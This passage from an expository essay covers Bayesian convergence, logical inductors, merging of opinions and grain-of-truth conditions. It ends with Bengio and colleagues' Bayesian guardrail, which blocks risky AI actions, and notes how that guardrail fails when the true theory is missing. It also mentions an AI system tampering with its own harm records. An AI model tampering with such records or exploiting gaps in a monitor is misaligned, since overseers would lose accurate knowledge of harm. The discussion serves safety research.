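As long as φ is undecided, it might be the next item, so her credence in it is at least μ(φ). Its negation might also come next, so her credence is at most 1 − μ(¬φ). If both weights are 0.001, nobody can push her credence below 0.1% or above 99.9% without settling φ. The halving trick eventually stops working because, however many consequences of φ she hears, φ is still at least as likely as before to be the next item.

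Her credence also converges. This is obvious if φ is eventually decided. If it isn't, we can choose a finite set of sentences, including φ, such that all the sentences outside the set together weigh less than 1% as much as φ. With a probability of at least 99%, future draws would then settle φ before reaching any sentence outside the set. Her credence therefore depends almost entirely on which combinations of truth values within the set are still possible. There are finitely many combinations, so after some point the announcements stop ruling any out, and from then on her credence can move by only a percentage point or two. We can make this remaining movement as small as we like by choosing a set that leaves out less weight.

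This argument works for every order of announcements, whereas Doob's theorem allows exceptions. The limit depends only on which sentences she eventually hears, not on their order.

But the bounds are much weaker for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have weights above 0.01. For nearly all others, the bounds allow a credence to swing between 1% and 99% many times before it settles. The prior is also a poor model of a selective teacher, because the reasoner expects the next proof to come from the same fixed weights however slanted the proofs have been so far.

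### Prices that no simple trader can exploit

Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, gave up Bayesian updating on proofs. They treat a credence as the price of a share that pays $1 if a sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems, and the prices change.

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares at these prices. Its orders on day n may depend on all prices so far, but a program must produce them in time polynomial in n, and the size of each order must vary continuously with the prices. On day n, the trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems proved by that day. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound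 but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can buy one share a day. Once the deductive process has proved the sentence, each new share is a sure gain of 50 cents. The trader could lose at most what it spent before the proof, but its gains grow without limit.

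Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that combines all the polynomial-time traders, each on a budget, into one large trader. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These gains total at most $1 over all time, so the large trader can't exploit the prices. If any one trader could exploit them, the large trader could too, so none can. Suitable prices exist because trades vary continuously with prices. Between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither.

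### Convergence without a prior over beliefs

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ didn't, there would be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, with the price below the lower one infinitely often and above the higher one infinitely often. A trader could buy a share whenever the price fell below 40 cents and sell it when the price rose above 60. It would make at least 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40. Its profits would have no limit, so the prices would not be a logical inductor. (The actual proof uses a trader that buys and sells gradually, to satisfy the continuity rule.)

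This trader is the bettor from the proof of Doob's theorem, but the argument here doesn't need the martingale property or a probability measure over possible price paths. The criterion directly forbids unlimited profit, so the number of crossings is finite with certainty. Small violations of the martingale condition don't matter either, because the credence that crept back and forth between 0.4 and 0.6 would give this trader unlimited profit.

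The drawback is that, unlike Doob's theorem, the criterion doesn't limit how often a price can be expected to rise from 0.4 to 0.6. If you replace a logical inductor's prices on the first billion days with nonsense, the result is still a logical inductor, because traders can't make unlimited profit from a finite number of bad days. The criterion alone therefore implies nothing about how soon a credence settles. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds and is impractical.

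A reasoner's credences can also converge even if she reasons badly. For example, she could give every sentence credence 0 until she saw a proof, and then switch to 1. A logical inductor does better because traders can profit from any pattern they notice before the proofs arrive. If a program can list a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the inductor's credence in the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to have appeared by then.

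In the limit, theorems have credence 1 and refutable sentences have credence 0. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limits strictly between 0 and 1. The limit can't be 0 because a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25, another below 12.5, and so on. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect infinitely many shares for $1 in total. Since the axioms never refute the sentence, it would always be consistent for every share to pay $1. A trader who bets against the sentence in the same way rules out a limit of 1.

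The consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is such a sentence, provided the axioms are in fact consistent. An inductor using those axioms never approaches certainty about it. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to there being no proof of a contradiction shorter than f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases.

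### Calibration

The calibration theorem concerns a sequence of sentences that are all provable or refutable and that a program can write down in polynomial time. Suppose we select each nth sentence whose credence on day n lies between a and b, giving partial weight to cases near the edges, and the total weight is infinite. If the frequency of truth among the selected sentences converges, its limit lies between a and b. If the frequency doesn't converge, it still has a limit point in that range, meaning that it comes arbitrarily close to some number in the range infinitely often.

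The second possibility can occur even when the credences are as good as they could be. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a cluster are true if some extremely distant digit of π is even, and false if it is odd. If nobody can predict the digit, the right credence is 50%. But each cluster, once complete, makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the frequency of truth at that point is either at least about 90% or at most about 10%. If the digits really are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign 50%, and its record looks badly calibrated most of the time.

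Calibration alone is a weak requirement, since a forecaster can improve her record at 80% by giving that credence to a few things she is sure of. A stronger theorem applies to cases selected by any polynomial-time rule that uses past and present prices, as long as the weights it gives the cases vary continuously with those prices and have an infinite total. The difference between the weighted average credence and the weighted frequency of truth then has 0 as a limit point, so it can converge only to 0. It does converge if the selected cases are far enough apart that a program can work out each answer before the next case comes up.

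### Trusting later thoughts

Skyrms had to assume the reflection principle, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove something like it for logical inductors. Let f(n) be a day later than n that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n), and again take a sequence of sentences that a program can write down in polynomial time. On day n, the inductor has a credence in the nth sentence and an expected value for the credence it will have in that sentence on day f(n). The difference between the two shrinks to zero as n grows. This is an approximate form of conservation of expected evidence for a reasoner who learns by thinking, with no guarantee of how soon the approximation becomes good.

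However, full reflection would be a mistake. Logicians can construct a sentence φ that says "on day f(n), the credence in φ will be below 0.5". Suppose the credence on that day will be exactly 0.5. Then φ is false, so the present credence in φ given that supposition should be 0, but reflection requires it to be 0.5.

The self-trust theorem avoids this by making the supposition slightly blurred. Let I be a quantity that is 0 if the later credence in φ is p or less, rises in a straight line to 1 as that credence goes from p to p + δ, and is 1 above that. Writing E for the expectation on day n, and counting φ as 1 if true and 0 if false, the theorem is

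E(φ · I) ≥ p · E(I), up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows.

The numbers p and δ may change with n, but δ is always positive. If E(I) stays bounded away from zero, we can divide by it to get, roughly, that the present credence, conditional on the later credence being above p, is at least p. If E(I) goes to zero, the theorem doesn't constrain this conditional credence, because both sides of the inequality go to zero.

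So an inductor gives the paradoxical sentence a credence near 0 if it conditions on its later credence being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 if it conditions on that later credence being extremely close to 0.5. Similarly, if the nth sentence is "the credence in this sentence on day n is below 0.8", its credence on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows. The credence ends up so close to 0.8 that no trader can profit by guessing which side it is on.

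A commenter on Demski's essay *Reflective Bayesianism* questioned whether this is really trust in oneself. A logical inductor has credences about a program that happens to be its own, but nothing in the mathematics identifies that program as "me". Demski agreed that this is a philosophical problem but thought one could set it aside for now. It matters more for a physical machine, which might stop running the program correctly.

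### Is it irrational never to settle?

In an earlier essay, Demski proposed a general principle based on the convergence argument from logical induction. It says that a reasoner may change her mind in almost any way, but that it is irrational to keep changing it forever without settling. In the proof, a bookie buys a bet on a claim from her when her credence is low, and cancels the bet for a fee when her credence is high. If her credence swings forever, he can do this again and again.

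The commenter objected that this works only within logical induction, or if the agent knows that her credence won't converge. Unlike in an ordinary Dutch book, the bookie can't be sure of a profit unless he knows that the swings will continue. If he buys a ticket for 40 cents and the credence then falls to 0, he has lost 40 cents. If the agent also knows that the swings will continue, an orthodox Bayesian could use that knowledge just as well, so radical probabilism adds nothing. The commenter also asked how a view that only relaxes the Bayesian rules could guarantee something that those rules do not.

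Demski conceded the inconsistency, said that radical probabilism is only "mostly a generalization" of the Bayesian view, and admitted not having learned how versions without logical induction handle convergence. The argument is sound within logical induction, because prices fail the criterion if a trader makes unlimited profit at limited risk, even if that profit was not known in advance. Demski also defended the betting approach as substantive, since the criterion came first and the algorithm followed soon after.

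The objection succeeds against the general principle. Suppose a Bayesian watches a fair coin but thinks it must be one of two biased ones. Her credence about which one it is swings forever, although she is certain that it will settle. Each of the bookie's trades is fair given her beliefs, so no ordinary Dutch book can be made against her. Yet she loses an unlimited amount to a trader who follows a very simple rule. Whether that makes her irrational depends on whether rationality requires doing well in the world as it is, or only by the standard of her own prior. Someone who thinks it requires only doing well by her own prior can accept everything in *Logical Induction* and still deny that a rational person's beliefs must settle.

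## Whether beliefs settle on the truth, and whether two reasoners agree

Consider again the Bayesian who watches a fair coin but is sure that it is biased. Suppose she gives probability ½ to a heads-chance of 1/3 and ½ to a heads-chance of 2/3. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so

odds of 2/3 against 1/3 = 2^(heads − tails).

With a fair coin, the lead of heads over tails is a random walk, which reaches +10 and −10 infinitely often. Her credence in 2/3 is about 99.9% at +10 and about 0.1% at −10, so it never settles. This is consistent with Doob's theorem because, under her prior, the frequency of heads is certain to approach 1/3 or 2/3, and the sequences in which it approaches ½ therefore have probability zero.

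If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, heads slowly pull ahead and her credence settles on a falsehood: she becomes certain that the heads-chance is 2/3. The same happens with a heads-chance of 50.0001%, although it takes about 250 billion tosses for the drift to match the typical size of the random swings. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) states the general rule for independent observations. If the truth is not among the hypotheses, credence concentrates on those closest to it in relative entropy, which measures how much worse than the truth a hypothesis predicts on average. The two hypotheses are equally close to the fair coin, so in that case her credence settles on neither.

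### A grain of truth

If she gives the fair coin a prior probability of 1% and splits the rest between the two biases, the odds that the coin is fair start at 1:99. A result of 50 heads in 100 tosses is (9/8)⁵⁰ ≈ 361 times as probable with a fair coin as with either bias, so it raises those odds to about 3.6:1. After 100 heads in 200 tosses, they are about 1,300:1. If the coin is fair, her credence in that hypothesis almost surely tends to 1.

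A prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the process that actually generates the data. If that probability is 1%, the prior probability of any event is at least 1% of its true probability. Any event with prior probability zero therefore has true probability zero, including the exceptions that Doob's theorem allows. A reasoner with this prior expects at most two rises in her belief from 0.4 or lower to 0.6 or higher, so the true expected number is at most 100 times that, or 200.

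The argument requires only that the true measure give probability zero to every event that the prior gives probability zero. This condition, called absolute continuity, is weaker than a grain of truth, which is a simple way to guarantee it.

Adding hypotheses doesn't always help. Suppose a reasoner allows for every possible chance of heads, but the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on. The frequency of heads keeps swinging between about 5/6 and 1/6, and her forecast for the next toss swings with it. She could add this pattern to her prior, but there will always be others she has left out.

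### Is it arrogant to expect success?

The philosopher Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that Bayesians must be certain they will reach the truth, even about claims on which infinitely many sequences of observations would fool them. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to stay fair forever or to stick at some toss and repeat that result from then on. If it sticks, she gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to its sticking at toss n.

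When a new run of identical results starts at toss n and lasts through toss 2n, her credence that the coin sticks rises above ½. When the run breaks, her credence drops. A sequence in which every run is longer than all the tosses before it therefore makes her credence swing forever. She gives such sequences probability zero, because a fair coin has only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of extending the run that far, and these chances have a finite sum.

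But whatever happened in the first million tosses, the rest could still follow this pattern. For every k, any finite sequence of tosses can be continued so that her credence crosses ½ at least k times. Topologists call a set defined by countably many conditions of this kind "residual" and regard it as large. Belot concludes that she is ignoring a large set of failures, and that Bayesian theory requires her to ignore it.

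Jessi Cisewski and colleagues reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that Belot's standard is self-defeating, because it requires extreme opinions of its own. The sequences in which the frequency of heads swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1 are also residual, since enough heads can always bring the frequency above 99% and enough tails can then bring it below 1%. Someone who let topology guide her credences would have to take seriously the idea that even an ordinary coin's frequency of heads never settles.

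Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, adds that nobody can keep an open mind about everything, because there are uncountably many infinite sequences and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. A closed mind can also be reasonable. If a person is sure that the tosses are independent with a fixed chance of heads, then once she has seen both a head and a tail, she can rule out the coin landing the same way on every toss from some point on.

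These replies refute the claim that she should expect to fail. An adversary who chose the results could force the sequence into a residual set, much as Demski's malicious teacher chose which theorems to prove. That is a reason to worry about selected evidence, but it doesn't make failure likely when nobody is selecting it.

Huttegger later treated Belot's worry more sympathetically. *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* replaces the endless series of tosses with one whose length is a "nonstandard" number, larger than any ordinary whole number. If the coin is fair, a reasoner's credence that the last toss will land heads stays at ½ at every stage that a finite being could reach, so she can expect never to get near the truth. But she still expects only a limited number of noticeable changes of mind, so the guarantee that she will settle still holds. Whether she converges to the truth depends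 on whether an ordinary amount of evidence can bear on the claim.

### When two reasoners merge

Two people might come to agree even if neither can be sure of reaching the truth. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the main theorem about such agreement in 1962. They measured disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two people give to any one event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. A distance of 0 means complete agreement, and a distance of 1 means that one person is certain of something the other rules out.

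Suppose two people with priors P and Q condition on the same growing record. If P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then with P-probability one the distance between their forecasts tends to zero, which is called merging of opinions.

Only the person with prior P is thereby certain that they will merge. Suppose Ruth is certain that a coin is fair, while Sam thinks there is a 1% chance that it is fair and a 99% chance that it is biased to land heads with probability 2/3. Ruth gives probability zero to every event that Sam gives probability zero, so she is certain that his forecasts will approach hers. Sam thinks there is only a 1% chance of this. He expects to become sure that the coin is biased, and he knows that Ruth will never change her forecasts. For both to be certain of merging, each prior must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

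The proof follows the likelihood ratio Zₙ, the probability that P gave to the first n observations divided by the probability that Q gave them. By Q's lights, this ratio is a martingale. It is never negative and its average is always 1, so Doob's theorem says that it converges. Absolute continuity ensures that, with P-probability one, the limit is finite and above zero. For any finite continuation of the data, P's conditional probability divided by Q's is the later ratio divided by the present one. Once the ratio has almost stopped changing, this quotient is close to 1 for nearly all continuations, so the two forecasts nearly coincide. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, derives the exact distance:

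dₙ = E_Q(|Z_∞ − Zₙ| given the data so far) / (2Zₙ).

For Ruth and Sam, this distance equals Sam's current credence that the coin is biased.

Full agreement can take a long time. A QuantEcon lecture simulates a sceptic who at first expects heads on 1/9 of tosses and an optimist who expects them on 8/9. Both watch a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, but the total variation distance has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. By the lecture's approximation, reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

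The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't cover this simulation, because both people spread their priors smoothly over all heads-chances and so give probability zero to a heads-chance of exactly 0.65. They agree because, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, such smooth priors lead to nearly the same bell-shaped posterior once there is enough data.

Two people can agree completely about future observations and still disagree about their cause. Suppose someone reports an endless series of heads. The coin may have two heads, or the reporter may be leaving out the tails. Both explanations predict the same reports, so someone who starts out thinking the first is twice as likely as the second will always think so, and someone who starts with the opposite view will keep it too.

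### Disagreement that lasts

Shared evidence can also make people disagree more in the short run. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two people who give a claim G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Both think a coin is fair and unrelated to G. Let A be the claim that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. Both give A a probability of ½. Once they see how the coin lands, their credences in A become 0.1 and 0.9 if it is heads, or 0.9 and 0.1 if it is tails, though neither has made a mistake.

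Nielsen and Stewart replace absolute continuity with the weaker condition that Q gives positive probability to any finite body of evidence that P does. The person with prior P must then be certain that the distance between the two people's forecasts will go to either 0 or 1 in the long run. Nielsen and Stewart call this the consensus-or-polarization law. For example, Sam expects consensus with Ruth with probability 1% and polarization with probability 99%.

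Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, because no rule determines whose prior one's own should be absolutely continuous with respect to. The condition also doesn't measure how close two opinions are. If one person gives an event a probability of one in a million and the other gives it zero, the first person's prior violates the condition, but probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 are compatible with it. Members of a scientific community may often share enough assumptions to satisfy the condition, but that is an empirical claim, and relying on it means assuming much of the agreement from the start.

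In 1987, Vladimir Vovk found a way to compare two forecasters without assuming that either one's probabilities are true. He asks whether the data look random under each forecaster's probabilities. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to a forecaster if it passes every statistical test of her probabilities that a program can generate. Each test is a list of sets of sequences. The nth set has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under her forecasts, and a sequence fails the test if it lies in every set.

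Suppose a sequence is random relative to one computable forecaster. Vovk's theorem says that it is also random relative to another exactly when the squared Hellinger distances between their next-step forecasts have a finite sum. For forecasts p and q of a coin toss, the squared distance is

(√p − √q)² + (√(1−p) − √(1−q))².

If one forecaster always says ½ and the other always says 2/3, every toss adds about 0.029, so the sum is infinite and the data must refute at least one of them. Forecasts that converge to each other can still be incompatible if they converge too slowly. If the second forecaster instead says ½ + 1/(4√n) on toss n, that toss adds about 1/(16n), and the sum is still infinite.

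Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, characterise randomness through weak merging, which is agreement about the next observation only. Their theorem concerns a computable forecaster who gives every finite sequence positive probability. Another computable forecaster counts as sufficiently similar to her if, by her own probabilities, the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio between them stays bounded. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to her exactly when, for every sufficiently similar forecaster, the relative entropies between their next-step forecasts along the sequence have a finite sum. The theorem identifies the sequences on which agreement is guaranteed, whereas Blackwell and Dubins show only that agreement has probability one.

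A 1% grain of truth satisfies the similarity condition, because the true process can't give the data more than 100 times the probability that the prior does. The expected relative entropies therefore sum to at most ln 100, or about 4.6, over all time. The squared error of a forecast is at most half its relative entropy, so the expected squared errors sum to at most 2.3. If the observations are yes-or-no outcomes, the reasoner should miss the true probability by ten percentage points or more at most 230 times on average, however long she watches.

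### Reasoners who predict one another

Economists use these theorems to study whether players in a repeated game will learn to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that rational players eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. As Huttegger and colleagues note, the result requires the actual play to be absolutely continuous with respect to the players' beliefs.

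The grain of truth condition is hard to meet when each player is reacting to the other's predictions. Suppose two people repeatedly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Each has a list of deterministic strategies the opponent might be using, gives every one positive probability, and plays the best response to her forecast. If the first player's strategy is on the second player's list, the second player learns to predict it and eventually wins every round. The same is true with the players swapped. Since they can't both win every round, at least one player's list must leave out the opponent's actual strategy, so she has no grain of truth.

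Ronald Miller and Chris Sanchirico suggest that economists accepted absolute continuity because it looks mild when there are only finitely or countably many possibilities, since a player can then give every possibility positive probability. But an endless game has uncountably many possible histories, so every prior must give some events probability zero, and the opponent's actual play may be one of them.

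Randomised strategies can avoid this difficulty, but each player's beliefs must then include opponents who reason about that player in turn. A Bayesian who considers every computable opponent can't in general carry out her own calculations on a computer, so the opponents she considers don't include reasoners like her. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved this problem in 2016 with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. When asked whether such a program outputs 1 with a probability above p, the oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random. The random answers prevent a program from creating a contradiction by consulting the oracle about its own output and then doing the opposite.

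With the oracle, a player can give positive probability to every strategy that a program using the oracle could follow, and her own best response is one of those strategies. Opponents who all reason this way can therefore all have a grain of truth. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, so this shows that the condition is consistent but not how a real player could meet it.

### A guardrail that relies on the truth being listed

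Bengio and colleagues apply results of this kind to AI safety. They want a guardrail that blocks an AI system's actions when those actions are too likely to cause harm. Nobody knows the true probability of harm, so the guardrail estimates it under many theories of the world and uses the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible.

Doob's posterior consistency theorem applies to independent observations and is stronger than his convergence theorem, which implies only that a credence will settle somewhere. The consistency theorem assumes that a theory is drawn at random according to the prior and that independent observations are then generated from it. If no two theories give the observations the same probabilities, credence in the chosen theory almost surely tends to 1. This follows from Lévy's theorem, because the frequencies in an endless series of independent observations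 identify the theory. With countably many theories, the result holds for each one that has positive prior probability. With uncountably many, it may fail for some theories, but the prior gives the set of all such theories probability zero.

An AI system's observations are rarely independent, since its own actions affect what it sees next. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove a weaker bound. Let π₀ be the prior probability of the true theory and πₙ its probability after n observations. For any δ between 0 and 1, with true probability at least 1 − δ,

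πₙ ≥ δ·π₀ at every stage.

If the true theory starts at 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its probability never falls below 0.05%.

To see why, let T(x) be the true probability of the next observation x, and M(x) the probability that the reasoner gives it after averaging over her theories. Bayes' rule multiplies πₙ by T(x)/M(x), so

E(1/πₙ₊₁) = Σ T(x)·M(x)/(πₙ·T(x)) ≤ 1/πₙ,

where the sum runs over the observations that the truth allows. The expected value of 1/πₙ never rises, and by the maximal inequality the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

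The guardrail can therefore keep a list of every theory whose current probability is at least 0.05%, which is at most 2,000 theories. There is at least a 95% chance that the true theory is always on the list, and if it is, the most pessimistic forecast from the listed theories is never below the true probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly more inclusive list.

The bound doesn't guarantee that beliefs will settle on the true theory. Suppose one theory describes when harm occurs and another describes when the system records harm. As long as the recording works, no observation can distinguish them. The guardrail keeps both theories, so if tampering with the records is harm under the first, the system can avoid tampering from the start.

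The guarantee makes the guardrail too cautious. In an experiment, an agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten binary digits, and a reward above a threshold counted as an explosion. The 1,024 strings had equal prior probability, so a 95% guarantee requires a cutoff below about 0.005%. With cutoffs near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With moderate cutoffs, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' forecasts.

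All of these bounds require the true theory to be on the list. Take the reasoner who considers only heads-chances of 1/3 and 2/3, and suppose tails means harm and the real heads-chance is 51%. After enough tosses, even the cautious guardrail drops the more pessimistic theory and puts the probability of harm at 1/3, when it is really 49%. If its limit is 40%, it will allow the toss. Bengio and colleagues leave open the problem of finding bounds that need only partial theories, so that no single theory has to be right about everything.
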